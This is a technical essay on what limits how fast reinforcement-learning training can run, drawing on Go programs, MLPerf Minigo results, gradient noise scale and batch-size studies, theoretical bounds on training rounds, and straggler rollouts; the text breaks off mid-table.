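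The number of successive networks, rather than the number of games, determines the shortest possible training time for AlphaGo Zero. Enough machines could in principle play all 4.9 million games in 100 seconds, but they would all be played by an untrained network, and the resulting policy would be weak. AlphaGo Zero played about 25,000 games with each accepted network before checking whether a newer one should replace it, or about 196 rounds in total. If each round had to finish before the next began, the games alone would take at least 196 × 100 seconds, or about five and a half hours, on any number of machines. DeepMind overlapped playing and training, so this is not a strict limit on the real run, which took 72 hours.

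AlphaZero, which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, used much more hardware. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes 5,000 first-generation TPUs for self-play and 64 second-generation TPUs for the updates. That is about 78 self-play chips for each chip used for updates, although the two generations differ in speed. Most of the hardware was used for self-play because it is the easiest part to run in parallel. Systems such as IMPALA use the same division between actors and learner for video games.

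| Program | Training hardware | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, human games | 50 GPUs | 3 weeks | Predicted 57% of expert moves |
| AlphaGo, reinforcement learning | 50 GPUs | 1 day | Won 80% against the policy it started from |
| AlphaGo, value network | 50 GPUs | 1 week | Judged positions for the search |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 64 GPUs for updates; self-play hardware undisclosed | 3 days | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
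| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | As above | 21 days | Matched AlphaGo Master |
| The same run, continued | As above | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 for updates | 9 hours | Beat the leading program Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, Go | As above | 34 hours | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 9 days | Superhuman play |
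| Minigo | 800 Cloud TPUs | 10 days | Level with ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo | Fewer than 30 V100 GPUs | 19 days | Beat ELF OpenGo's final network |

AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against leading professionals. The three AlphaGo Zero training times come from two separate runs, so the 21-day program was not a continuation of the 3-day one. People disagree about how much AlphaGo Zero's rapid progress implies about AI in general.

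The table does not isolate the speed-up from hardware for any pair of programs. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and AlphaZero did so after 8, which is 4.5 times as fast. But DeepMind never disclosed how many chips generated AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, so outsiders cannot calculate the efficiency. The training method also changed. AlphaZero ran half as many simulations per move and used batches twice as large. In AlphaGo Zero, each new network had to win at least 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate games. AlphaZero dropped this test, which removed a delay between updating the network and using it in self-play.

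DeepMind's figures for AlphaZero also vary. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2018, reports 13 days of training for Go and 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, with 16 TPUs for the updates. The training time for chess stayed at 9 hours. A Go training time quoted for AlphaZero is therefore ambiguous unless the run is specified.

### Better algorithms and more hardware

DeepMind did not release its code, and several groups set out to reproduce the results. Tian and colleagues at Facebook trained *ELF OpenGo* (2019) on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs and reported superhuman play after nine days. A version of the program won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. *Minigo* (2019), a reproduction on Google's public cloud, reached about the same strength as ELF OpenGo in ten days on 800 Cloud TPUs. Its developers report that the system was difficult to scale up because the settings affect one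 another in ways they could follow only with dedicated monitoring tools.

David Wu reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 V100s, or about 1.4 GPU-years. He puts ELF OpenGo at 74 GPU-years, based on about two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs, and calls the difference a fiftyfold reduction in computation. Counting only the nine days in Facebook's paper would give 49 GPU-years and a 35-fold reduction. Both programs used the same kind of GPU, so nearly all of the difference comes from the training method.

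Some of Wu's changes extract more information from each game. In AlphaZero's method, the value network learns only from who won each game. KataGo also learns to predict the winning margin and who will own each point of the board. When Wu removed these extra predictions, training needed about 1.65 times as much computation to reach the same level. KataGo also searches most moves quickly and only a random minority thoroughly, so it finishes more games per GPU-hour and still gets some high-quality moves to imitate. Wu estimates the benefit at a factor of 1.37. The factor was 1.6 for layers that let the network take in the whole board at once, and 1.55 for inputs specific to Go, such as which stones are close to capture.

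The reduction factors for the changes Wu tested separately multiply to about 9. The rest of the fiftyfold reduction presumably comes from choices he did not test separately, such as starting with a small network, which plays fast, and moving to larger ones as the games improved.

KataGo's training took 19 days, longer than ELF OpenGo's two weeks, because Wu used his better method to reduce the hardware needed, while Facebook used far more GPUs to shorten its run. KataGo would very probably have needed more than seven hours on 2,000 GPUs. That estimate (19 × 30 ÷ 2,000 days) assumes perfect efficiency across a 67-fold increase in hardware, which the benchmark results below make very unlikely.

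Since late 2020, volunteers have supplied the GPUs for KataGo's main training run. Their computers download a recent network, play games with it and upload the records to a central server, which updates the network. Home computers on ordinary internet connections can do this because the games are independent and the records are small. The volunteers' contributions vary from day to day, but the run does not depend on any one machine finishing on time. By 2024 the run had moved to a network with 28 blocks of layers, up from 20 in Wu's original run. The project has made KataGo much stronger, but it does not provide a measurement of speed-up because it has no fixed target or set of machines.

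### A benchmark with a fixed target

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that lets companies compare hardware by timing the same training job on each system. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that the benchmarks measure how long a system takes to reach a target quality, not its throughput. Minigo was its reinforcement-learning job. In MLPerf's Closed division, every entrant must train an equivalent network with an equivalent method, which removes most of the differences that make AlphaZero and KataGo hard to compare.

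Mattson and colleagues found that training time varied a lot between Minigo runs, even when they fixed the random seed. Entrants therefore run the job ten times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the other eight. In *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, MLCommons, which manages the benchmarks, puts the remaining uncertainty at very roughly 5% in either direction for jobs like this one. The measured time also excludes system start-up and up to 20 minutes of model preparation, which is longer than the fastest Minigo runs take.

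The first version of the Minigo benchmark, in 2018, used a 9-by-9 board. Training ended when the network could predict 40% of the moves in a set of human games. Mattson and colleagues had picked Go partly because its self-play spends most of its time in the neural network, whereas many other reinforcement-learning tasks spend it in a simulator. But NVIDIA entered only the other six benchmarks in that round, explaining that much of Minigo ran on CPUs and could therefore "only offer limited scaling". The CPUs apply the rules of Go and keep track of the search tree, while a network for a small board needs little computing. By Amdahl's law, the CPU work would have limited the speed-up from faster or additional GPUs, which would mostly have been idle.

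The next round, v0.6 in 2019, supports this explanation. NVIDIA entered this time, with a best time of 13.57 minutes. It also reported 3.65 hours per accelerator from a machine with eight V100s. Dividing by eight gives about 27 minutes for that machine, so NVIDIA's largest system was only about twice as fast. Intel trained the same program in 14.43 minutes on 32 two-processor servers without GPUs, according to AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019).

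For round v0.7 in 2020, MLCommons enlarged the job to the full 19-by-19 board, which it considered closer to real research. The target became a 50% win rate against a fixed, previously trained network. On a single eight-GPU machine, training took about 11 times as long as in v0.6, even though NVIDIA had moved to its newer A100 chips. The work that could be split across GPUs had grown much more than the rest.

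### The results on 8, 256 and 1,792 GPUs

For MLPerf v0.7, NVIDIA reported 17.07 minutes for its largest system and 39.96 hours per accelerator. In *MLPerf v1.0 Training Benchmarks*, NVIDIA explains that it calculates the per-accelerator figure by multiplying the time on an eight-GPU server by eight, rather than by timing one GPU. Its later comparisons with v0.7 are consistent only if it calculated the v0.7 figure the same way, so the eight-GPU run took about 299.7 minutes, or just under five hours.

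NVIDIA says it ran Minigo on up to 224 of its DGX A100 machines with eight GPUs each, or 1,792 GPUs in total. The results chart in Silverton Consulting's *ai ml dl hardware performance results from mlperf* (2020) lists a run with the same number of GPUs and another with 256 A100s. It gives their times as 17 and 30 seconds respectively, but the unit must be minutes, since NVIDIA reports 17.07 minutes for the largest system. Silverton's figure for 256 GPUs is rounded, so percentages calculated from it are approximate.

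| A100 GPUs | Minutes | Speed-up | Parallel efficiency | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 299.7 | 1 | 100% | 40 |
| 256 | 30 | 10.0 | 31% | 128 |
| 1,792 | 17.07 | 17.6 | 8% | 510 |

NVIDIA used 224 times as many GPUs and finished training 17.6 times faster. The first 32-fold increase cut the time from five hours to half an hour, which most researchers would find worth the threefold rise in GPU-hours. The next sevenfold increase saved another 13 minutes but quadrupled the GPU-hours.

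The other entries in Silverton's chart used different hardware, so they are of little use for measuring scaling. Training took 35 minutes on 512 of NVIDIA's older V100s, 151 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips, and 409 minutes on an Intel system with 32 CPUs. The Intel system's time was not much longer than that of eight A100s. Even on the larger board, Minigo suited CPUs better than most neural-network training does.

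### Estimating the floor

The simplest description of these times is Amdahl's law, written in minutes instead of speed-ups:

T = a + b ÷ n

Here T is the training time in minutes, n is the number of GPUs, a is the fixed part and b is the work to be shared, in GPU-minutes. The runs on 8 and 1,792 GPUs give two equations:

299.7 = a + b ÷ 8

17.07 = a + b ÷ 1,792

Subtracting the second from the first gives b ≈ 2,271 GPU-minutes, and so a ≈ 15.8 minutes. On this estimate, the work shared among the 1,792 GPUs took only 1.3 minutes and the rest took almost 16 minutes, so adding more GPUs could save at most 1.3 minutes.

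A formula with two numbers fitted to two measurements always matches them perfectly, so the run on 256 GPUs is the test. For that run, the formula gives 15.8 + 2,271 ÷ 256, or 24.7 minutes. The actual time was about 30 minutes, more than a fifth longer. Rounding or a 5% uncertainty can't explain a difference that large, so the formula is too simple.

The formula's weak point is probably its assumption that each GPU stays equally productive. With more GPUs, each one has fewer games in progress and works less efficiently, so the time for the shared work shrinks more slowly than 1 ÷ n. Dividing that time by n to the power 0.83 instead of by n fits all three measurements and lowers the floor to about 14 minutes. But the new formula has three adjustable numbers for three measurements, so the fit does not test it either. A floor of 14 to 16 minutes seems reasonable for this version of the program,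 though the exact value is uncertain.

NVIDIA's description of Minigo suggests why adding GPUs would still leave a floor of 16 minutes. The program trains in repeated cycles, which NVIDIA calls generations. More GPUs let it play a generation's games in parallel, but each generation still has to wait for its games to finish, for a round of updates, and for the new network to reach the machines that play. If a run took 40 generations, for example, a 16-minute floor would leave 24 seconds for each. NVIDIA had already removed one source of overhead by no longer restarting the program's processes at every generation.

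### Later rounds

NVIDIA entered Minigo again in the next three rounds, still with A100s. The eight-GPU times below are its per-accelerator figures divided by eight.

| Round | 8 GPUs, minutes | Largest system, minutes | GPUs in largest system | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.7 (2020) | 299.7 | 17.07 | 1,792 | 17.6 |
| v1.0 (2021) | 269.5 | 15.53 | Not stated | 17.4 |
| v1.1 (2021) | 264.9 | 15.47 | Not stated | 17.1 |
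| v2.0 (2022) | 255.7 | 16.23 | 1,792 | 15.8 |

Over two years, software improvements cut training time by 15% on eight GPUs and by 5% on 1,792. The largest system in v2.0 (GPU count from NVIDIA's summary of that round) was slightly slower than the largest in v1.1, though within the benchmark's usual uncertainty. Improvements that make each GPU faster at its share of the work would produce this pattern, because they help a small system much more than one that spends most of its time on work that adding GPUs does not shorten.

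In v2.0, NVIDIA kept Minigo at 1,792 GPUs even though it had more available. By 2021 its own supercomputer, Selene, had 4,480 A100s, and the company used more than 4,000 GPUs for two of the other v2.0 jobs. The most likely explanation for the plateau is that more GPUs would not have made Minigo noticeably faster, although NVIDIA did not publish a test of this.

Using the times that NVIDIA reported for v2.0, it is possible to compare Minigo with jobs that learn from a fixed set of examples.

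| Job in v2.0 | 8 GPUs, minutes | Largest system, minutes | GPUs | Speed-up | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 27.2 | 0.32 | 4,216 | 85 | 16% |
| Language (BERT) | 15.9 | 0.21 | 4,096 | 76 | 15% |
| Object detection (RetinaNet) | 84.4 | 4.25 | 1,280 | 19.9 | 12% |
| Speech recognition | 28.8 | 2.15 | 1,536 | 13.4 | 7% |
| Go (Minigo) | 255.7 | 16.23 | 1,792 | 15.8 | 7% |

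Minigo had by far the longest of these best times, and it was about half as efficient as image classification, which used more than twice as many GPUs. Speech recognition was no more efficient than Minigo, so reinforcement learning is not the only kind of training that scales this badly. All five jobs were far below 100% efficiency, which is normal when companies use their largest systems to set speed records.

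The plateau is good evidence that this program had little more to gain from additional A100s, but it does not establish a minimum time for learning Go to the same standard. NVIDIA's times of 15.53 and 15.47 minutes are already just below the 15.8-minute floor from the simple fit to v0.7, so software can lower that floor. A faster chip could also lower it by shortening the steps in each generation. A method that learns more from each game might reach the target in fewer generations, but MLPerf last offered Minigo in round v2.1, and entrants in its Closed division could never change how the program learns. KataGo's extra predictions, for example, would have broken the rule on equivalent networks.

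## Larger batches in place of successive updates

Minigo's training time levelled off at about 16 minutes, probably because each generation had to wait for the one before it. Developers can often shorten such a sequence by using larger batches, because each update then draws on more experience and the run needs fewer updates. How much this helps depends on how noisy the updates were to begin with.

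### Why averaging more rollouts helps

The exact gradient is an average over every rollout the policy could produce, and the learner estimates it from a batch. A single rollout gives a poor estimate because luck affects its reward. A policy can win a game despite a terrible move, and the update then reinforces that move along with the good ones. In other games the same move loses, so these errors tend to cancel when the learner averages over many rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the batch size. The typical error is then inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch 100 times as large has a tenth of the error.

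When noise dominates the gradient estimates, ten small-batch updates move the policy mostly at random and make a little progress overall. One update that combines all ten batches and takes a larger step makes about the same progress in a single iteration of the training loop, and its rollouts can run in parallel on more GPUs.

Larger batches help less once the estimate is close to the exact gradient. Two different batches would then give almost the same update, so doubling the batch size doubles the computation but barely improves the update. Even the exact gradient can't finish training in one step, because it only describes the effect of small changes to the current weights. After a large step, the best direction is different, and the learner has to calculate it again from new rollouts.

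### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a way to estimate where the benefit runs out. They call their measure the gradient noise scale, and its simplest version is

noise scale = sum of the variances of the gradient's components ÷ squared length of the exact gradient

The variances are measured across gradients computed from single examples, which may be rollouts, steps or tokens. For example, a policy with only two weights might have an exact gradient of (3, 4), whose squared length is 25. If the variances of the two components across rollouts add up to 25,000, the noise scale is 25,000 / 25 = 1,000 rollouts. Averaging over 1,000 rollouts cuts the total variance to 25, which makes the noise as large as the signal.

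Developers can measure the noise scale with little extra computation in data-parallel training. On average, the squared length of an estimated gradient equals the squared length of the exact gradient plus the total variance divided by the batch size. In the example, a GPU with 100 rollouts would compute a gradient with an average squared length of 275 (25 + 250). After ten such GPUs average their gradients, the result has an average squared length of 50 (25 + 25). Developers can use these two averages to solve for the exact gradient's squared length (25) and the total variance (25,000).

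To connect noise with training time, McCandlish and colleagues calculated how much one update can reduce the loss, L, a quantity that training tries to make small. After a step of size ε along the estimated gradient, the expected loss is approximately

L − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) ÷ B)

Here G is the exact gradient, B is the batch size, H is a matrix that describes how the slope changes as the weights move, and Σ describes the noise in a single example's gradient. The term with |G|² is the progress. The last term works against it, partly because the slope changes along the way (GᵀHG) and partly because of noise (tr(HΣ) ÷ B, where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal). The best choice of ε gives

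progress per update = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + Bnoise ÷ B)

where Bnoise = tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG. This is the noise scale with each direction weighted by its curvature. If the curvature is the same in every direction, H cancels and the simpler ratio remains.

It therefore takes 1 + Bnoise ÷ B updates to match one noise-free update. For a run that would need Kmin noise-free updates, the number of updates (K) and the number of samples (N) are

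K(B) = Kmin × (1 + Bcrit ÷ B)

N(B) = B × K(B) = Kmin × (B + Bcrit)

In theory, the critical batch size, Bcrit, equals the noise scale averaged over the run. With very large batches, the number of updates, K, approaches its minimum, Kmin. With very small batches, the number of samples, N, approaches its minimum, Kmin × Bcrit.

Suppose a run has a Kmin of 1,000 updates and a critical batch size of 1,000 rollouts. Suppose also that each GPU handles 100 rollouts a minute and that the run uses one GPU for every 100 rollouts in the batch, so every update takes one minute.

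| Batch size (rollouts) | GPUs | Updates | Rollouts used | Hours | Speed-up | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 11,000 | 1.1 million | 183 | 1 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 2 million | 33 | 5.5 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 11 million | 18 | 10 | 10% |

At the critical batch size, the run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of rollouts. The first tenfold increase in GPUs saves 150 hours and raises the number of rollouts by 82%. A second tenfold increase saves only 15 more hours and multiplies the number of rollouts by 5.5.

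The formula for K has the same form as Amdahl's law, with Kmin as the part that more hardware cannot shorten. In this example, training takes at least 1,000 minutes, or just under 17 hours, however many GPUs are used. The critical batch size therefore limits how large a cluster one run can use efficiently.

### Measurements on Atari and Dota

McCandlish and colleagues admit that many assumptions behind their derivation are unfounded. They consider one update at a time, assume an ideal step size and treat the examples as independent. The last assumption is especially weak in reinforcement learning, because consecutive frames of a game look alike and the data change whenever the policy does.

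The evidence for the formula is experimental. The team trained models with many batch sizes, searching for the best learning rate for each. They recorded how many updates and examples each run needed to reach several fixed levels of performance, and fitted the formula to these results to find the critical batch size. They then compared the critical batch size with the noise scale measured during a single run.

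The reinforcement-learning experiments used A2C on seven Atari games and PPO on Dota 2, a video game in which teams of heroes fight over a map. One version of Dota had two players in a restricted part of the map, and the other had two teams of five.

| Task (batch sizes in frames) | Critical batch, early in training | Critical batch, average | Noise scale, early in training | Noise scale, average |
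|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, seven games | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota, one against one | 50,000 | 3 million | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota, five against five | Not measured | Over 8 million (estimate) | 100,000 | 24 million |

The Atari results mostly followed the predicted curve, but they scattered widely in games such as Pong because the team didn't average over repeated runs. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten. It was too high for Atari and ten times too low for one-against-one Dota, and McCandlish and colleagues could not explain why. They lacked the computing power to find the critical batch size for the full game of Dota, so their estimate is the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was using. OpenAI later tested the effect of batch size on that game more directly.

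Both quantities typically grew at least tenfold during training, so a large cluster helps least at the start of a run. In one-against-one Dota, the average critical batch size was 60 times the early value. As a policy improves, the exact gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so the learner needs more examples to estimate the gradient's direction.

Developers could respond by increasing the batch size as training proceeds. McCandlish and colleagues derived a rule that makes the batch size proportional to the square root of the noise scale. They tried it only on a program that reads house numbers in photographs. They predicted an efficiency gain of about 4%, and the gain they measured was also modest, though sometimes larger than predicted.

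The team's comparison between games matters more for training time. Dota's noise scale was about a thousand times that of Atari, but the number of updates needed to train a policy did not differ by nearly as much. The team tentatively suggested that much of the extra computing for more powerful models could run in parallel. If so, a harder task would mainly require more GPUs, and training time would grow much less than total computing. Two kinds of game are thin evidence for such a general claim, but the team gave a plausible reason to expect it. They argued that examples from a complex task have less in common, so each one adds more information to the batch.

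### Keeping the learning the same when the batch changes

A larger batch can replace several smaller ones only if the developer adjusts other settings to compensate. In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) call an algorithm batch size-invariant if these adjustments can largely restore its original behavior as a function of the number of examples processed. For such an algorithm, doubling the batch size and making these adjustments halves the number of updates without changing the number of samples needed to reach the target performance.

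In plain gradient descent, the learning rate should rise in proportion to the batch size. One update on 2n examples at twice the learning rate then differs from two successive updates on n examples each only in where the gradient for the second n examples is computed. The single update computes it at the original weights, while the successive updates compute it after the weights have moved a little. If the batches are far below the critical size, that small move hardly changes the gradient, so both procedures end at nearly the same weights.

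Most current systems use the Adam optimizer, which divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. With small batches, that size comes mostly from noise and halves when the batch becomes four times as large, which doubles Adam's steps. Doubling the learning rate is then enough to make the steps four times as long, so the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

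PPO needs a further change because the batch size affects how quickly its policy can move. PPO limits how far an update can move the policy from an older version, normally the one that collected the rollouts, and changing the batch size changes how old that version is. Hilton and colleagues replaced that version with a moving average of recent weights, whose age they could hold constant. In the PPO variant they used for their main test, the extra calculation added about 3% to training time.

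They tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They started with 256 copies of each game and repeatedly cut the number by a factor of four until one was left. According to their listed settings, this reduced the batch from 8,192 steps per policy update to 32, so a run of 100 million steps took about 12,000 updates with the largest batch and 3 million with the smallest. The average final scores for these two batch sizes differed by only 0.052 on a normalized scale from 0 to 1. The game Heist accounted for most of the gap, for reasons the team could not find, and without it the difference was 0.019.

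The adjustment to Adam's learning rate mattered most. Without it, training became very unstable at the smallest batch sizes. The team only reduced the batch from its usual size, so their results don't show how far it could be enlarged.

### Value-based methods

The noise scale is a poor guide to the batch size for value-based methods such as DQN and Ape-X. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) calculated the noise scale for simulated control tasks by comparing gradients from batches of 64 and 1,024 steps. The critical batch size they estimated this way correlated only weakly with the batch size that worked best.

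Rybkin and colleagues found that the best batch size shrank as the learner made more updates for each new step of experience. For a simulated running robot called Cheetah, their fitted rule gives a batch of 560 steps at one update per new step and 208 at eight. They attribute this to overfitting. Frequent updates and large batches both train the learner on the same stored steps more often, and it begins to fit them at the expense of new situations.

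"Best" here means the batch size that reached a given score with the least experience. The critical batch size instead measures how far a larger batch will reduce the number of updates, so large batches could still save time in value-based training. But the finding does mean that developers can't use the noise scale to choose a batch size for these methods, and that the formula for N(B) leaves out a disadvantage that matters when the learner reuses old experience.

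Reuse also allows the opposite trade-off, using more updates to reduce the experience needed. On one set of tasks, the team's fitted curve implies that making four updates per new step instead of one reduces the experience needed by 23% but triples the total number of updates. This trade-off suits a physical robot better than a fast simulator.

### A language model on fixed hardware

In their August 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested how well these ideas apply to language models. Their 30-billion-weight model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an open model that they trained with GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems. They first removed problems the model always solved and those it never solved within about 16,000 tokens. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the team varied the number of problems per update from 64 to 4,096. The 77% target is for average accuracy on the 2024 and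 2025 AIME competitions, with 32 attempts at each problem.

The team set the learning rate with the square-root rule for Adam:

learning rate = 0.000001 × √(problems per update ÷ 128)

Every other setting stayed the same, and all the runs used the same machines. The table gives the results, with minutes per update calculated from the other columns.

| Problems per update | Answers per update | Updates | Answers to target | Minutes per update | Hours | Accuracy at that point |
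|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 4.1 | 13.56 | 78.8% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 6.0 | 11.90 | 77.5% |
| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 | 9.54 | 76.7% |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 17.5 | 8.77 | 78.6% |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 33.7 | 8.42 | 77.2% |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 73.4 | 14.68 | 79.6% |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 140.0 | 14.00 | 78.0% |
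| 256, learning rate not raised | 2,048 | 100 | 204,800 | 10.2 | 16.93 | 77.4% |

Increasing the batch from 128 problems to 1,024 cut the number of updates needed to reach the target from 120 to 15. The model learned as much from each answer as before, so it needed the same number of samples. But training time fell by only 29%, because the same GPUs had to do all the work and each update took almost six times as long. The whole saving came from a 41% rise in throughput. Most of that rise came from the earlier increases in batch size, and going from 512 problems to 1,024 saved only 21 minutes.

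With 2,048 problems per update instead of 128, the run needed 1.6 times as many answers and took longer on this hardware, finishing in 14.68 hours.

A laboratory with more GPUs might still choose the larger batches, because the number of updates kept falling, to 6 at 4,096 problems. Li and colleagues did not test this, but their figures allow a rough estimate, assuming that the number of GPUs grows in proportion to the batch and every update takes the same six minutes as with 128 problems. The run with 1,024 problems would then take an hour and a half on eight times the hardware, and the run with 4,096 would take 36 minutes on 32 times the hardware. Going from the first run to the second would cut the time by 60% but use 60% more GPU-hours. A real cluster would be slower than this estimate, because the longest answers would still take as long to write and the GPUs would have more data to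 exchange.

The team compared runs at checkpoints about 40,000 answers apart, which is a third of the answers needed to reach the target in most rows. Runs with the same listed total of 122,880 answers could therefore differ considerably in how many they actually needed. The run with 2,048 problems had reached 79.6% by its listed checkpoint, so it may have passed 77% well before that, and the 1.6-fold penalty may be too high. The run with 256 problems had not quite reached the target after 60 updates. Li and colleagues place the crossing between 60 and 80 updates, which would mean 9.5 to 12.7 hours, so this run may have saved no time. The gain at 1,024 problems is more certain because that run did reach 77%.

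The gradients' lengths are separate evidence for a limit at about the same batch size. If a gradient is almost pure noise, doubling the batch should shorten it to 0.71 times its previous length. The typical length fell at nearly that rate as the batch grew from 64 to 1,024 problems. From 2,048 to 4,096 problems, it fell only to 0.82 times its previous length, which suggests that noise no longer dominated.

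Putting that 0.82 into the relation between gradient length and batch size gives a noise scale of roughly 3,700 problems, or 30,000 answers. With that noise scale, the formula for N(B) predicts that samples-to-target will rise to 1.2 times the reference value at 1,024 problems, 1.5 times at 2,048 and 2.0 times at 4,096. The measured ratios were 1.0, 1.6 and 1.6. The agreement is reasonable given the coarse checkpoints, but this is a rough calculation from typical gradient lengths, not a measurement of the critical batch size.

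Li and colleagues also tested whether batch size in GRPO should be measured in problems or in answers. Runs with 128 problems and 8 answers each learned at about the same rate as runs with 64 problems and 16 answers each, so batch size is better measured in answers, at least for groups of those sizes. In a second experiment, they trained one of Tencent's own models with PPO on mathematics, science and logic problems. Learning per answer stayed about the same from 256 to 2,048 answers per update but got worse at 4,096. In the GRPO runs, the useful range extended to at least 8,192 answers, so a developer can't assume that a batch size suitable for one model and task will suit another.

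Better tuning might shift the limits in both experiments. The team adjusted only the learning rate and acknowledges that other settings may also need to change at the largest batch sizes.

### Tasks that need a minimum number of rounds

These measurements all concern particular algorithms, and a better algorithm might need fewer updates. Some mathematical results hold for every algorithm, but they concern the number of rounds of data collection, not the number of updates. In each round, the learner chooses a plan for how to act, gathers a fixed number of rollouts, and can change the plan only after the round ends. It can make any number of updates between rounds.

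One enormous round may not be enough. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and ten possible actions at each step, only one of which lets the policy continue. At first the policy can only guess. With a million rollouts, it can try every combination of the first six actions, but it will almost never get much further. In the next round it can repeat those six and search for the next six, so it needs about 167 rounds in all. Making each round a million times larger would let it find 12 actions at a time, which would only halve the number of rounds, to about 83.

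*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a general limit of this type. The theorem covers tasks of H steps in which the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are linear functions of d known numbers that describe the current state and action. It assumes that d is at least 2 and H at least 3. The learner may use any policies it likes and collects N rollouts per round, where N can grow only polynomially with d, H, the required precision and the logarithm of the required reliability. Unless the number of rounds is greater than

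(H − 2) ÷ (2 × ⌈log_d(NH)⌉)

there is a task of this kind on which the learner has at least an 18% chance of ending with a policy that falls short of the required precision. The brackets mean rounding up, and log_d is the logarithm to base d.

With d = 10, H = 1,000 and a million rollouts per round, the formula gives a minimum of 56 rounds. Raising the number of rollouts per round to a trillion lowers the minimum to 34. The theorem does not include the number of GPUs, because it would apply even if every rollout in a round ran at the same time.

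*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a similar limit for learners that must also keep their losses low while they learn, and the minimum again grows with the number of steps. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a much weaker dependence on d, which describes the size of the problem. The number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to log log d, which is only about 5 when d is one billion (using base-2 logarithms). Because this minimum still grows with d, no fixed number of rounds is enough for every problem.

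In practice these limits are loose. The theorem about H shows only that some difficult task exists, and most real tasks are easier than a combination lock because a policy gets some reward for partial success or can apply what it learns in one situation to others. Existing systems also use more rounds than the 56 in the example. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 650 rounds of generation, and AlphaGo Zero used about 196 sets of games.

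The number of updates needed also depends heavily on the starting policy. Li and colleagues needed as few as six, even though each answer could be thousands of tokens long, because their model could already solve every training problem some of the time. A policy that almost never succeeds at first is closer to the theorem's case. It has to learn the early part of the task before it can get any experience of the later part, and more GPUs do little to shorten that sequence.

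## Waiting for the slowest rollout in each round

Larger batches and a capable starting policy can reduce the number of rounds in a run. In synchronous training, the length of each round depends on its slowest rollout, because the learner cannot update the policy until every rollout has finished. GPUs that finish early sit idle. Engineers call a rollout or machine that holds up the others a straggler.

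### Why larger rounds have slower stragglers

A larger round is more likely to contain a very slow rollout. Let F(t) be the probability that one rollout finishes within t seconds. If n independent rollouts start together, the probability that all of them finish within t seconds is F(t)ⁿ. The expected duration of the slowest rollout is the area under the curve 1 − F(t)ⁿ. This duration grows with n because F(t)ⁿ shrinks as n increases wherever F(t) is between 0 and 1.

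The growth depends on how the durations vary. In a simple case, a rollout is equally likely to finish in any given second, however long it has already run. If n such rollouts have an average duration of m, the first finishes after m ÷ n on average and the second after a further m ÷ (n − 1). The last one runs alone for an average of m. The expected length of the round is therefore

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

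| Rollouts in the round | Chance of including one of the slowest 1% | Expected duration of the slowest, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 8 | 8% | 2.7 |
| 64 | 47% | 4.7 |
| 1,024 | Over 99.9% | 7.5 |
| 8,192 | Over 99.9% | 9.6 |

With 1,024 rollouts, more than two-thirds of the round would be spent waiting for the last tenth to finish. Real answers have a maximum length, so adding rollouts stops making rounds longer once nearly every round contains an answer that reaches the limit.

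Larger batches still reduce the total wait. When Li and colleagues increased the batch from 1,024 answers per update to 8,192, they needed an eighth as many updates, while each wait would be 28% longer in this simple model.

### The token-by-token floor

A policy that writes 100 tokens a second needs 640 seconds, or almost 11 minutes, to write an answer of 64,000 tokens. Extra machines can write other answers in that time, but they can't start on the second half of this one before the first half exists. If each of 1,000 updates had to wait for one such answer, the run would take at least 7.4 days, however many machines it used.

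Developers could reduce the maximum answer length, but that would cut off some answers before they reached a correct solution. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied training runs for several kinds of task and found that correct answers to questions about images were generally longer than wrong ones. Developers could instead generate each token faster, by using more GPUs for one answer or by guessing several tokens ahead.

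### How much time goes to waiting

Rollouts take up most of the time in typical training runs for language models. The figures below come from *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025). A step includes the rollouts, the scoring and the update.

| Model and task | Hardware | Rollouts' share of a step |
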